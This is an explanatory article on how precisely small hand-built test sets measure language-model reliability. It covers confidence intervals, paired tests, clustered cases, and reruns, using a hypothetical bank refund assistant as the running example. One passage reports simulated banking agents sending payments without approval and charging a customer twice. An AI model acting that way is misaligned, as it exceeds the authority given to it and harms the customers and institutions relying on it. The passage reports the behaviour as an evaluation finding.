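# What small hand-built test sets can show about language-model reliability

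## What a score on a small case set is taken to prove

Before an organisation puts a language model to work, it usually tests the model on a case set, a fixed collection of examples whose right answers it already knows. The model's accuracy is the share of cases it handles correctly, and its failure rate is the share it doesn't. Many case sets hold only a few dozen to a few hundred cases. Many are also hand-built, which means that people wrote the cases or picked them one by one instead of sampling at random from what users send. The score on such a set is often the main evidence that the model is reliable.

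A hypothetical bank plans to offer customers an assistant, built on a language model, that tells them whether a disputed card payment qualifies for a refund. Staff who handle disputes write 300 test cases, each with a customer's message, the relevant account details and the verdict that the bank's rules require. The assistant gives the required verdict on 291 of them, so its accuracy is 97% and its failure rate is 3%. The people deciding whether to launch it see "97% accurate" on a slide and read it as a forecast that about 9,700 of every 10,000 customers who ask will get the right answer.

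That forecast is about real use, meaning the inputs a deployed model receives, in the proportions in which they arrive. The staff's 300 cases differ from real use, and it is an open question whether the score carries over to it.

For the bank, reliability means how seldom the model fails in real use. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar definition, calling a model reliable on a kind of task if it always, or nearly always, answers clear questions correctly. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more broadly for agents, which are models that act through software tools. Its four parts of reliability are how consistently an agent behaves across repeated runs, how well it copes with changed conditions, how closely its confidence tracks its success, and how much harm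 its failures do. In the theory of testing, reliability is a property of the test and means that repeated measurements agree. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is perfectly reliable in this sense. The bank's case set could likewise give consistent scores while the assistant gives customers bad advice every day.

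### Why people build small sets by hand

The most obvious reason these sets stay small is the expert labour they require. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, puts human evaluation at upwards of $1,000 per thousand items and an automatic exact-match check at about a cent, both rough figures from earlier studies. Writing a good case is also slow. In *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, the AI developer Anthropic advises that two experts in the field should independently reach the same pass-or-fail verdict on it. For *τ-bench*, a set of simulated customer-service conversations, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) wrote an instruction for each simulated customer, ran a model on it, read the transcript, removed anything ambiguous and started again. They ran each retail task more than 40 times in the process, and they say they gave up quantity for quality. For *τ-Knowledge* (Shi,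 Zytek and colleagues, 2026), two reviewers who had not written the tasks audited every one of them and worked through at least one solution by hand.

Privacy is another reason to use invented customers. The bank's log of disputes would be the natural source of realistic cases, but it contains customers' names, purchases and complaints, so the bank cannot publish it or share it freely with an outside tester. Relying on invented data also affects which jobs people test. Yao and colleagues chose shops and airlines partly because plausible data for them are easy to make up, and left medicine, tax and law for later.

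Public material has a different drawback because the model may have seen it in training. For this reason, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, wrote the programming problems in their HumanEval set by hand. They had trained their model on code from GitHub, where more than ten public repositories held solutions to problems from a single competition website. To reduce the same risk, Rupawalla (2026) does not publish the tasks in *Bank-World*, which simulates office work in banking.

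A dispute that could ruin a customer may appear in a log only a few times a year, and an assistant that has not launched has no log. Commey recommends asking subject experts for critical cases because logs may not contain them. An experienced member of the disputes team can write such a case in an afternoon.

The sizes of four published sets show what these pressures lead to.

| Case set | Cases | Content | Source |
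|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | Short programming problems | Chen and colleagues |
| τ-bench | 165 (115 retail, 50 airline) | Customer-service conversations | Yao and colleagues |
| τ-Banking | 97 | Bank-support requests, disputed transactions among them | Shi and colleagues |
| Bank-World | 50 | Office tasks at two simulated banks | Rupawalla |

Language models helped make the last three, so only HumanEval is hand-written throughout. The invented bank's set, with 300 cases, would be larger than any of them. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) say that small, specialised sets are becoming more common, and warn that the usual error bars are too narrow for them.

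Many small sets are a sensible size for their purpose, which is to show developers whether a recent change broke something. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, reasoning that early changes to a system tend to have large effects, which a small sample will show. Commey suggests 50 to 200, few enough to run after every change. In one example Commey reports, adding generic rules to the user's prompt cut a small model's passes from 26 of 30 cases to 9 of 30 on a test of answering from supplied documents. Developers can act on a drop that large without a precise estimate. Commey also states that these suites are too small to estimate reliability in production, a warning that is easily left out when the score is presented.

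The meaning of a 97% score also depends on the set's purpose. Anthropic separates tests of new abilities, which should start with a low pass rate, from regression tests, which check that a system still does what it used to do and should pass nearly every time. If an earlier version had answered all 300 of the bank's cases correctly, the nine failures would mean that later changes had broken nine correct answers.

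### Six claims behind one number

People use a score like 291 out of 300 to support at least six different claims:

1. The model can fail at something, or can succeed at it.
2. It scored 97% on these cases.
3. It would score about 97% on similar cases.
4. It is right 97% of the time in real use.
5. It almost never fails badly.
6. It is better than another model.

A single case is enough to show that a model can fail. If the answer key is right, the bank's nine wrong verdicts prove that the assistant can get those nine disputes wrong, and further testing can't change that. One of Rupawalla's tasks was enough to show that all four models under test could charge a simulated customer twice for the same fees, which they did in 27 of 32 attempts altogether.

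A single success likewise proves only that a model can succeed. Rupawalla gave each model eight attempts at each of 25 tasks that involved a conversation with a simulated bank employee. xAI's Grok 4.7 succeeded at least once on 22 tasks but didn't succeed all eight times on any of them. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded at least once on only 14, but it succeeded on every attempt at five of those. Grok 4.7 therefore did better by the number of tasks a model can do at all, and GPT-6.1 Sol did better by the number it can do repeatedly. The second measure matters more to the bank's customers because they mostly ask only once.

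The uncertainty in a score depends on whether the score is taken to describe "these cases" or "similar cases". The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) names the two quantities separately in *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed questions in a set, and generalized accuracy is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the set contains only some of the questions it could have included. NIST notes that two models may differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider population. The bank knows that its assistant scored 97% on the 300 cases, but it can only estimate what the assistant would score on 300 more written by the same staff.

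A larger sample does not by itself show how a system will perform in real use. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a companion chapter to the one on reliability, describes how a result such as 430 correct answers out of 500 turns into a statement about how a system will behave once deployed. More questions give a more precise estimate of performance on questions of that kind, but the added precision doesn't help if that performance is a poor guide to deployment. In the chapter's hypothetical example, a coding test takes its questions from a popular tutorial site, and the models that trained on the site score highest. Their scores are stable from run to run, but they measure memory. NIST, in a list of open research questions, says that people generalise some evaluation results beyond the test setting without justification. Rupawalla avoids this by limiting the results to the 50 tasks and making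 no claim about banking work in general.

"It almost never fails badly" is a separate claim, because accuracy counts every failure the same. The bank's nine errors might all have sent customers to fetch an unnecessary receipt, or one might have told a customer whose account had been emptied by a thief that no refund was due. The score is 97% either way. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey, says that agents commonly have mostly harmless failures and a few catastrophic ones. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% would still average out well.

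On Bank-World's conversational tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 completed the most attempts in full, 88 of 200, while Grok 4.7 tied for the fewest with 73. Rupawalla then checked nine of those tasks for payments that went out without approval or in an amount nobody had approved. Among the attempts that made a payment, Opus broke the approval rule in 11 of 61 and Grok in none of 67. With so few tasks and attempts, this is weak evidence that Grok is the safer model in general, but decent evidence that a ranking by accuracy need not match a ranking by serious error.

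When two assistants face the same 300 cases, an easy set tends to raise both scores. If it raises them about equally, the comparison can still be valid even though neither score is a good forecast. But differences between models are often small compared with the uncertainty. Opus had 88 full successes, against 73 each for Grok and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but each total comes from only 25 tasks, and Rupawalla found the differences on the conversational tasks inconclusive. On the measure that gives partial credit, Gemini overtook Opus when a different model did the grading.

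### The argument from score to real use

Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, point out that evaluations look like simple measurements and are really inferences, with assumptions that usually go unstated. For the refund assistant, the inference starts from 291 correct answers out of 300 and needs five premises:

1. **The answer key is right.** If it is wrong in places, some of the nine failures were good answers, and some of the 291 successes merely repeat the key's mistake.
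2. **The cases are independent.** If many of them are variations on a few disputes, 300 cases carry the information of a much smaller number.
3. **There are enough of them.** If there are too few, luck in which cases the staff happened to write can move the score by several points.
4. **They represent real use.** If customers send a different mixture of disputes, or harder ones, the score describes a population that the assistant will never meet.
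5. **They include rare cases**, the kinds of input that seldom occur in real use. If those are missing, the score contains no information about how the assistant handles them.

These are supposed to imply that the assistant is right about 97% of the time in real use and that it has no unexpected failures in unusual kinds of dispute.

None of these premises can be taken for granted. On most of the fifteen well-known test sets that Vendrow and colleagues examined, faulty questions or answers accounted for more than half of the apparent model failures, and genuine failures were hidden among the rest. Commey used a fixed procedure to expand 15 to 20 hand-written originals into each 30-case set, so it would be generous to count the cases as 30 independent pieces of evidence. This hardly matters for a drop as large as 26 to 9, but it would matter a good deal if the 26 were quoted as a pass rate.

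How many of the listed conditions must hold depends on the claim. To say that the assistant can fail, the bank needs a correct answer key for one case the assistant got wrong. To report the score on these 300 cases, it needs a correct key for all of them. A claim about similar cases also requires the test cases to be independent and numerous enough, and a claim about real use requires them to be representative as well. A comparison between two assistants needs the same support as a claim of the same scope about one. The cases must therefore be representative if the bank wants to know which assistant will serve its customers better, but not if it only wants to know which did better on a particular test.

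Rare cases matter mostly for the claim that the assistant "almost never fails badly". Suppose one dispute in a thousand is unusual in some way, and the assistant gets every one of these wrong. Its accuracy in real use drops by at most a tenth of a percentage point, so "right 97% of the time" is still about right. But if a wrong answer in those disputes costs a customer their savings, the claim about bad failures may be false.

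The last two premises also conflict. A set of 300 that matched real use exactly would not include something that happens once in a thousand disputes. If the staff include ten such cases on purpose, the set can show how the assistant handles them. But those cases then make up a thirtieth of the set instead of a thousandth, so the plain average over all 300 no longer estimates accuracy in real use.

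## How precisely a few hundred cases fix an accuracy

Suppose for now that the bank's answer key is right and that its 300 cases are independent random draws from a large pool of disputes like those customers will send. The score of 97% could still differ from the assistant's true accuracy on the pool, because the score depends on which 300 cases were drawn. This difference, called the sampling error, is easier to calculate than any other problem with a small case set.

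### The standard error

Let p be the true accuracy, the share of the whole pool that the assistant gets right. Count each right answer as 1 and each wrong answer as 0, so that the average over the pool is p. The variance is the average squared distance from that average. A share p of the cases lies at distance 1 − p, and a share 1 − p lies at distance p, which gives

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

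Variances of independent quantities add up, so the number of right answers in n cases has variance np(1 − p). The score is that number divided by n, and dividing by n divides the variance by n². This leaves p(1 − p)/n. Its square root is the standard error, the typical size of the sampling error:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

Testers don't know p, so they usually use the observed score instead. For the bank, this gives a standard error of √(0.97 × 0.03/300), or 0.98 percentage points.

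The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so halving it takes four times as many. The bank would need 1,200 cases to cut it to 0.49 points and 4,800 to cut it to 0.25. If the first 300 took the staff a month to write, the first halving would take three more months and the second another year.

The standard error also depends on the accuracy. With 300 cases, it is largest at 50% accuracy, where it reaches 2.9 points. The bank's standard error is only 0.98 points, but the bank cares about failures, and this is a third of its observed failure rate.

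### Four intervals for one score

A 95% confidence interval is a range produced by a procedure meant to capture the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. The share of experiments in which the procedure actually captures the true value is called its interval coverage, and it can be below 95%. Bowyer and colleagues, who warned that the usual error bars are too narrow for small sets, compare several such procedures. In the formulas below, p̂ is the observed score and z is 1.96, because 95% of a normal distribution (the bell curve) lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre.

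The most common procedure is the normal approximation. It rests on the central limit theorem, according to which the average of many independent draws follows a bell curve more and more closely as the number of draws grows. The interval is

p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n),

which for 291 of 300 runs from 95.1% to 98.9%. Its weakness is that the observed score does two jobs. A lucky draw with few failures makes the score too high and, at the same time, makes the standard error too small.

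Wilson's interval, from 1927, avoids this. It contains every possible true accuracy that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, where the standard error is the one that this true accuracy would produce. The lowest accuracy to qualify for the bank is 94.4%. The standard error there is 1.33 points, and 94.4 plus 1.96 times 1.33 is 97.0. Solving the quadratic equation for both ends gives

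(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of the bell curve. Its lower limit is the accuracy at which 291 or more right answers would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper limit is the accuracy at which 291 or fewer would have that probability. Its coverage never drops below 95%, but the interval is usually wider than necessary.

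A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution describing how plausible each accuracy was before the test. Under the uniform prior, every accuracy from 0 to 100% is equally plausible. After S right answers in n cases, the updated distribution is a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + S and 1 + n − S, here 292 and 10, and the interval covers its middle 95%. Anyone who accepts the prior can say that the true accuracy lies in this interval with 95% probability. For the other three intervals, the 95% refers to how often the procedure would produce an interval containing the true accuracy over many repetitions of the test, although people often read them the Bayesian way too.

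| Procedure | 291 of 300 | 20 of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 95.1% to 98.9% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 94.4% to 98.4% | 83.9% to 100% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 94.4% to 98.6% | 83.2% to 100% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 94.4% to 98.4% | 83.9% to 99.9% |

With 291 of 300 answers correct, the procedures give nearly the same interval, but the difference could decide a launch. If the bank required a lower limit of at least 95%, the assistant would pass by the normal approximation and fail by the other three. The range also looks wider when expressed as wrong answers. The slide's forecast was 300 in every 10,000, and Wilson's interval runs from about 160 to about 560.

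The normal approximation fails for a score of 20 out of 20, because the estimated standard error, √(1 × 0/20), is zero. A model with a true accuracy of 90% would get all 20 right about 12% of the time, so a perfect score on so few cases is far from proving that a model makes no errors. For 19 out of 20, the approximation gives an impossible upper limit of 104.6%. Bowyer and colleagues found both faults when they put error bars on published results from a 20-question test of tool use.

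### How the intervals perform on small sets

Checking an interval's coverage requires knowing the true accuracy, so Bowyer and colleagues simulated their data. They drew 100 true accuracies uniformly between 0 and 100%. For each one, they generated 200 test sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 cases) and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy.

At 100 cases, the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, so they missed it 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. Intervals from the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed results thousands of times, also missed it too often. The bootstrap also shows no uncertainty for a perfect score, since every resample of 20 right answers is 20 right answers. Wilson's interval and the Bayesian one stayed close to 95% coverage even in the smallest sets, and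 the paper recommends these two for a single model's accuracy. Both take a line or two of code.

The simulation could favour the Bayesian interval, because the true accuracies came from the same uniform distribution that the interval uses as its prior. The paper checks this by repeating the simulation with true accuracies bunched together instead of spread evenly. The Bayesian intervals were then too wide in small sets, which is a safer error than being too narrow, and the problem faded fairly quickly as cases were added.

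The simulation stops at 100 cases, but the binomial distribution gives the coverage for the bank's test directly. If the assistant's true accuracy is 97% and the bank draws 300 independent cases, the normal approximation's interval contains the true accuracy 93.8% of the time and Wilson's interval 94.1%. The two intervals differ more in the direction of their misses. The normal interval lies entirely above the true accuracy 5.2% of the time and entirely below it 1.0% of the time, so when it misses, it usually overstates the assistant's accuracy. Wilson's interval lies entirely above it 2.0% of the time and entirely below it 3.9% of the time.

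Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends computing standard errors from the central limit theorem and printing them in parentheses with every score, along with the number of questions. Bowyer and colleagues argue against this practice, but the two positions are fairly close. Miller states that the theorem needs a large number of questions and suggests that new test sets contain at least 1,000, while Bowyer and colleagues accept the normal approximation for sets of thousands. Both want error bars on every score and warn that related questions make the simple formula understate the error.

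Miller disagrees with Bowyer and colleagues about which formula to use for sets of tens to a few hundred cases. In an illustrative table, Miller applies the same formula to HumanEval's 164 problems as to a mathematics set of 5,000. Bowyer and colleagues would switch formulas for small sets, but they decline to name a size at which the normal approximation becomes safe, because that depends on the case. Their advice seems better for right-or-wrong answers, since Wilson's interval takes no extra effort and works at every size. Miller's general formula also covers partial credit, which Wilson's doesn't.

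### Comparing two assistants

Suppose a second assistant gets 285 of the 300 disputes right, two percentage points below the first. If the two had been tested on different sets of cases, the standard error of the gap would be √(SE₁² + SE₂²), or 1.6 points, and the 95% interval would run from −1.1 to 5.1 points. The bank couldn't rule out that the second assistant is as good as the first or better.

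Scoring both on the same cases usually gives a sharper comparison. Some of the sampling error comes from drawing an unusually easy or hard set of cases, and a shared set helps or hurts both assistants together. In symbols, the variance of the gap is

Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B),

where the covariance is positive if the two tend to find the same cases hard. If the two models' scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance. Miller, who uses this example, gives the cut as a third, but the formula and Miller's own inputs yield a half. Miller calls the reduction "free", since it needs no extra cases.

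The standard paired test for right-or-wrong answers is McNemar's, from 1947. It uses only the cases that exactly one assistant got right. If the assistants are equally accurate, each of those cases is equally likely to favor either one. Suppose the second assistant fails the same nine disputes as the first and six more. The split is then 6 to 0, and equally accurate assistants would produce a split at least that uneven, in either direction, about 3% of the time. If the two share only three failures, the split is 12 to 6, and the probability rises to about 24%. The totals are 291 and 285 in both situations, so the bank needs to keep the results for each case, not just the two scores.

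For small sets, Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian comparison, which gives the probability that one model is better than the other. With uniform priors and only the two totals as data, there is about an 89% probability that the first assistant is better. That is probably more useful to a manager than a result of "not significant".

Before running a comparison, the bank can work out how large a gap its case set is able to reveal. This is a power calculation. Miller gives the number of cases as

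n = (z₁ + z₂)² × v/δ²,

where δ is the gap to detect and v is the variance of the per-case difference between the models. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84. Miller carries the cut of a third over into a worked example, where v is therefore 1/9 and detecting a gap of 3 points takes about 969 questions. With the cut corrected to a half, v is 1/12 and the number falls to about 727. Turning the formula round, 300 questions would then detect a gap of 4.7 points.

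That value of v comes from models whose scores on individual questions spread evenly from 0 to 1, whereas the bank's assistants are nearly always right. For right-or-wrong answers, v is roughly the share of cases on which exactly one assistant is right. If that share is 5%, the smallest gap the bank can detect with its 300 cases is about 3.6 points. Detecting a one-point gap would take about 3,900 cases. If each assistant were tested on a separate set of 300 cases, the smallest detectable gap would be about 5.2 points.

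Upgrades to an already good assistant are especially hard to confirm. Suppose a new version raises the true accuracy from 97% to 99% and never breaks an answer that used to be right. On average it fixes six of the 300 cases, and with no new failures, six fixes is the minimum for significance at the 5% level in McNemar's test. The bank would see at least six fixes only 56% of the time, so it could remove two thirds of its failures and still have a 44% chance of an inconclusive result. Large effects are easier to confirm. Commey's drop from 26 passes to 9 out of 30 is more than five standard errors even by the unpaired formula, if one treats the cases as independent.

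Comparing more models also raises the risk of a false alarm. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed the published scores of nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions. Nine models make 36 pairs, so Chandrahas corrected for 36 comparisons. After the correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. They were 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, each a little over two standard errors, so any one of them would have been significant as a single planned comparison. A paired test might have separated more of the models, but it requires per-question results, which weren't public. Even so, if 14,042 questions leave gaps of about a point in doubt, a ranking based on 300 deserves little trust for gaps that small.

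### Which accuracy the interval describes

All four intervals treat the cases as a sample, so they describe what NIST calls generalized accuracy, not accuracy on the 300 cases. If the assistant always gave the same answer to the same message, there would be no uncertainty about its accuracy on those 300.

Language models often vary their answers, however, and then a single run leaves some doubt about the fixed cases too. Miller splits the variance of a score into two parts:

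(variance between cases + average variance within a case)/n.

The first part of the uncertainty arises because cases vary in difficulty and the set contains only some of the possible cases. Only adding new cases reduces it. The second part arises because the model may answer the same case differently next time, and running the same cases again reduces it. Only this second part matters when estimating accuracy on the fixed set itself.

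*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the full NIST report, applies this distinction to 22 models on three benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the common formula (the standard deviation of the results divided by √n) gave intervals that were valid for generalized accuracy but much too wide for accuracy on the fixed questions. Readers therefore cannot tell whether such intervals are right unless the evaluator says which accuracy they refer to.

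Keller and colleagues also propose generalized linear mixed models, a kind of regression that estimates each question's difficulty and each language model's ability together. These gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but required further assumptions about the data. They also separate the variance between questions from the variance between runs on the same question. In NIST's example, the tested language models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments are logically valid. On the table problems, they were more consistent on each individual question but differed more from one question to the next. Extra runs would therefore help less with the tables than with the logic, and extra questions would help more. The bank can't separate the two kinds of variance with one run of one assistant, because a single right or wrong answer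 per case doesn't show whether the case is hard or the assistant was unlucky.

### Whether 100 chosen questions can replace thousands

The square-root rule applies to random samples, so carefully chosen cases might give a more precise estimate. Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) report in *tinyBenchmarks* that 100 curated questions are enough to estimate a model's score on all 14,000 MMLU questions accurately. Perhaps 300 carefully written disputes could likewise represent a year of real ones.

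The methods behind such results start from a table that shows how a number of earlier models did on every question of the full benchmark. They then take two steps. The first is to choose a subset. One approach groups questions that the same models got right and wrong, takes one question from each group, and weights it by the size of the group. The second step is to predict the full score of a new model from its answers to the subset. This can be a weighted average or a regression fitted to the earlier models. It can also be item response theory, a family of models from educational testing in which the probability of a right answer is

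1/(1 + exp(−aθ + b)).

Here θ is the model's ability, b reflects the question's difficulty, and a reflects how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The earlier models' results determine a and b for every question, and the new model's 100 answers determine its θ. The formula then predicts the new model's results on the thousands of questions it wasn't given.

The extra precision comes from the earlier models' answers on the full benchmark. Without those answers, nobody would know which questions represent which others, and a subset of 100 would be no better than an ordinary sample of 100 and might be worse.

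Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested 11 such methods on 19 benchmarks, with full results from at least 84 models on each. In one experiment, they treated a random three quarters of the models as the earlier ones and predicted the scores of the rest. In another, they treated the weaker half as the earlier ones and predicted the scores of the top 30%, which is closer to what happens when a developer releases a better model. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

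| Method | Similar models, 50 questions | Similar models, 100 questions | Stronger models, 50 questions | Stronger models, 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of a random sample | 4.8 | 3.3 | 4.6 | 3.1 |
| Regression on a random sample | 2.9 | 2.1 | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Regression on the best of 10,000 random samples | 2.7 | 2.0 | 12.8 | 11.8 |
| Combined method from *tinyBenchmarks* | 3.3 | 2.1 | 4.7 | 3.4 |
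| AIPW | 3.3 | 2.3 | 4.0 | 2.8 |

For similar models the methods help, but choosing the questions carefully adds little, since a regression on randomly drawn questions did about as well. For stronger models, most of the methods did worse than a plain average, and the regressions missed by about 12 to 14 points. The exception was augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW), which predicts the new model's result on each unasked question and then corrects the total using its prediction errors on the questions the model did answer. It did slightly better than the plain average, but the advantage had almost disappeared by 200 questions.

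Zhang and colleagues conclude that no method beats a plain random sample twice as large, even for similar models. Their averages support this for stronger models, where AIPW with 50 questions was off by 4.0 points and a plain average of 100 questions by 3.1. But for similar models, regression with 50 questions was off by 2.7 to 2.9 points, compared with 3.3 for a plain average of 100. The methods can therefore save somewhat more than half the questions if the new model resembles the old ones.

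Later work has improved the predictions without removing that condition. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, choose questions one at a time, favouring those whose results are most informative about the overall score and overlap least with the questions already chosen. With results from 30 or more earlier models, this method beat the older ones on benchmarks scored right or wrong. It also tended to predict scores that were too high for the weakest models and too low for the strongest. Bowyer and colleagues advise against using their subsets on models much better or worse than the earlier ones, since such a model may pass or fail every question in the subset.

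*Scales++* (2025) calls it fragile to assume that future models will fail where past ones did, and instead selects questions by the mental demands they make. Using 0.25% of the questions on a large leaderboard, it predicted full scores with an average error of 3.2 points. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) still needs responses from earlier models, but those models need not all have answered the same questions.

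Some of these methods also discard questions that matter for reliability. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) describes discarding questions on which the tested models' results hardly vary. This makes sense for ranking models, because a question that every model passes doesn't help rank them. But if a new model failed such a question, its results on the remaining questions wouldn't show that failure.

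The bank can't get this kind of precision from its 300 disputes, because it has no larger benchmark for them to represent and no results from earlier assistants on one. Average errors of two or three points would also be nearly as large as its whole failure rate. A plain random sample of 100 cases does better, missing by only about 1.4 points on average when the true accuracy is 97%. If the bank later collected 5,000 disputes and ran a few dozen assistants on all of them, a chosen subset could help it track small changes between versions, which is the use Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao have in mind. It would still have to run the full test on a new assistant that was much better than the old ones.

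## Related cases, repeated runs and wrong answer keys

The calculations so far assumed that the bank's 300 disputes are independent and that its answer key is correct. But few teams write 300 unrelated cases. The bank's staff might write 30 template disputes and make ten variants of each by changing the shop, the amount or the customer's wording. If the assistant misapplies the rule behind one template, it will probably get several of the variants wrong, so a tenth variant adds less information than a new dispute would.

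### Thirty templates with ten variants each

Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, the factor by which related cases inflate the variance of a score. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies it to tests that try to provoke harmful answers, where many prompts are paraphrases of a few templates. The formula is

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Here m is the average number of cases in a group, and ρ is the intra-cluster correlation, which measures how strongly the results of two cases in the same group are correlated. It is 0 when knowing one result doesn't help predict the other, and 1 when all the cases in a group succeed or fail together. The formula comes from the variance of a group's total. If each result has variance v, the total has variance mv from the individual cases plus m(m − 1)ρv from the covariances between them, which add up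 to mv multiplied by the design effect. Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent cases that would give as much information.

For the bank, m is 10. If ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, and the effective sample size is 300/1.9, or about 158. The standard error grows from 0.98 to 1.36 percentage points. Using 158 cases instead of 300 widens Wilson's interval from 94.4–98.4% to 93.0–98.7%. Kaur warns that this substitution is only an approximation and recommends modeling the correlation directly, for example with a beta-binomial model, which lets each group have its own failure rate.

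Adding variants of the same templates soon helps little. With twenty variants of each template, the bank would have 600 cases but an effective sample size of about 207, and no number of variants could raise it above 30/0.1 = 300. If the staff instead added 30 new templates and kept ten variants of each, the bank would also have 600 cases, but its effective sample size would be about 316.

The value of 0.1 is an assumption, and questions within real groups can be much more alike. Miller measured how much correcting for related questions increased the standard error on three published test sets. DROP and RACE-H contain several questions about each reading passage, and MGSM contains the same mathematics problems in different languages. The last two columns below follow from Miller's figures if the groups within each set are the same size.

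| Test set | Questions | Groups | Growth of standard error | Effective sample size | Implied ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 times | about 1,030 | 0.54 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 times | about 2,890 | 0.09 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 times | about 710 | 0.28 |

Like the bank's set, MGSM has ten variants of each original. If the bank's variants were as closely related as MGSM's, its 300 cases would give about as much information as 85 independent ones.

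Vendrow and colleagues found an extreme example of related failures. After seeing a model wrongly answer a question about which of two events happened second, they generated more questions of the same form. Three models failed more than 85% of them, nearly always by naming the first event, while other models had no trouble. For those three models, a hundred such questions would have been little more informative than a handful.

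The bank can estimate the effect from its own results. Using Miller's formula for related cases, it subtracts the number of right answers expected at the overall accuracy (here 9.7 out of 10) from the actual number for each template, squares the differences and adds them up. The square root of that sum, divided by the total number of cases, is the standard error. If the nine failures fall on nine different templates, the standard error is 0.84 points, slightly below the 0.98 from the simple formula. If they fall on five templates, split 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1, it is 1.35 points, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.1.

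If all nine fall on one template, it is 2.95 points, and even that figure is unreliable because it depends on a single bad template. In that case, the bank would do better to report that the assistant has trouble with one template in 30, for which the Wilson interval is 0.6% to 16.7%.

### Running the same cases again

It is much cheaper to run the 300 cases ten times than to write 2,700 new ones, and both produce 3,000 answers. But extra runs reduce only the variance within cases. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this part "prediction noise" and the variance between cases "data noise". Averaging K runs of each case divides the prediction noise by K, so the variance of a score on n cases becomes

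(variance between cases + average variance within a case/K)/n.

Suppose the assistant always fails on 2% of disputes and fails about 1% of the time on each of the others. Its accuracy is then 97%, and the standard error depends on the bank's choices as follows.

| Test | Answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 300 cases, one run | 300 | 0.98 points |
| 300 cases, ten runs | 3,000 | 0.82 points |
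| 300 cases, a thousand runs | 300,000 | 0.80 points |
| 3,000 cases, one run | 3,000 | 0.31 points |

Miller warns against treating repeated answers as independent. If the bank did this with its 3,000 answers, it would report a standard error of 0.31 points instead of the correct 0.82. The design effect also applies here. The ten answers to each dispute form a group, and in this example their ρ is about 0.66, so the 3,000 answers give as much information as about 430 independent ones.

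Repeated runs could be more or less useful for other assistants with the same 97% accuracy. If an assistant always gave the same answer to the same dispute, further runs would add nothing. If every dispute had the same 3% chance of a wrong answer, ten runs would be as informative as one run on ten times as many disputes. The bank can get a rough idea of which is closer to the truth by running the test a second time and checking whether the same nine disputes fail again.

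Rerunning a fixed set cannot reveal data noise, the variation in scores that comes from the choice of questions. In an example from Wang, two models that never vary their answers take a test of 100 true-or-false questions and get 50 and 52 right. Every rerun would put the second model ahead by two. But a different 100 questions could easily reverse the order, since data noise gives each score a standard deviation of about five.

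Repeated runs are more useful for comparing two models on the same cases, because pairing already removes much of the data noise. Wang measured data noise and prediction noise for many pairs of models and found that prediction noise was usually larger in paired comparisons. On HumanEval's 164 problems, two models scoring around 50% must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant if each is run once and the comparison is unpaired. Either pairing or averaging over many runs lowers this to about 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. A bank choosing between two versions of its assistant therefore has a good reason to rerun its cases, even though the reruns would do little to improve its estimate of either version's accuracy.

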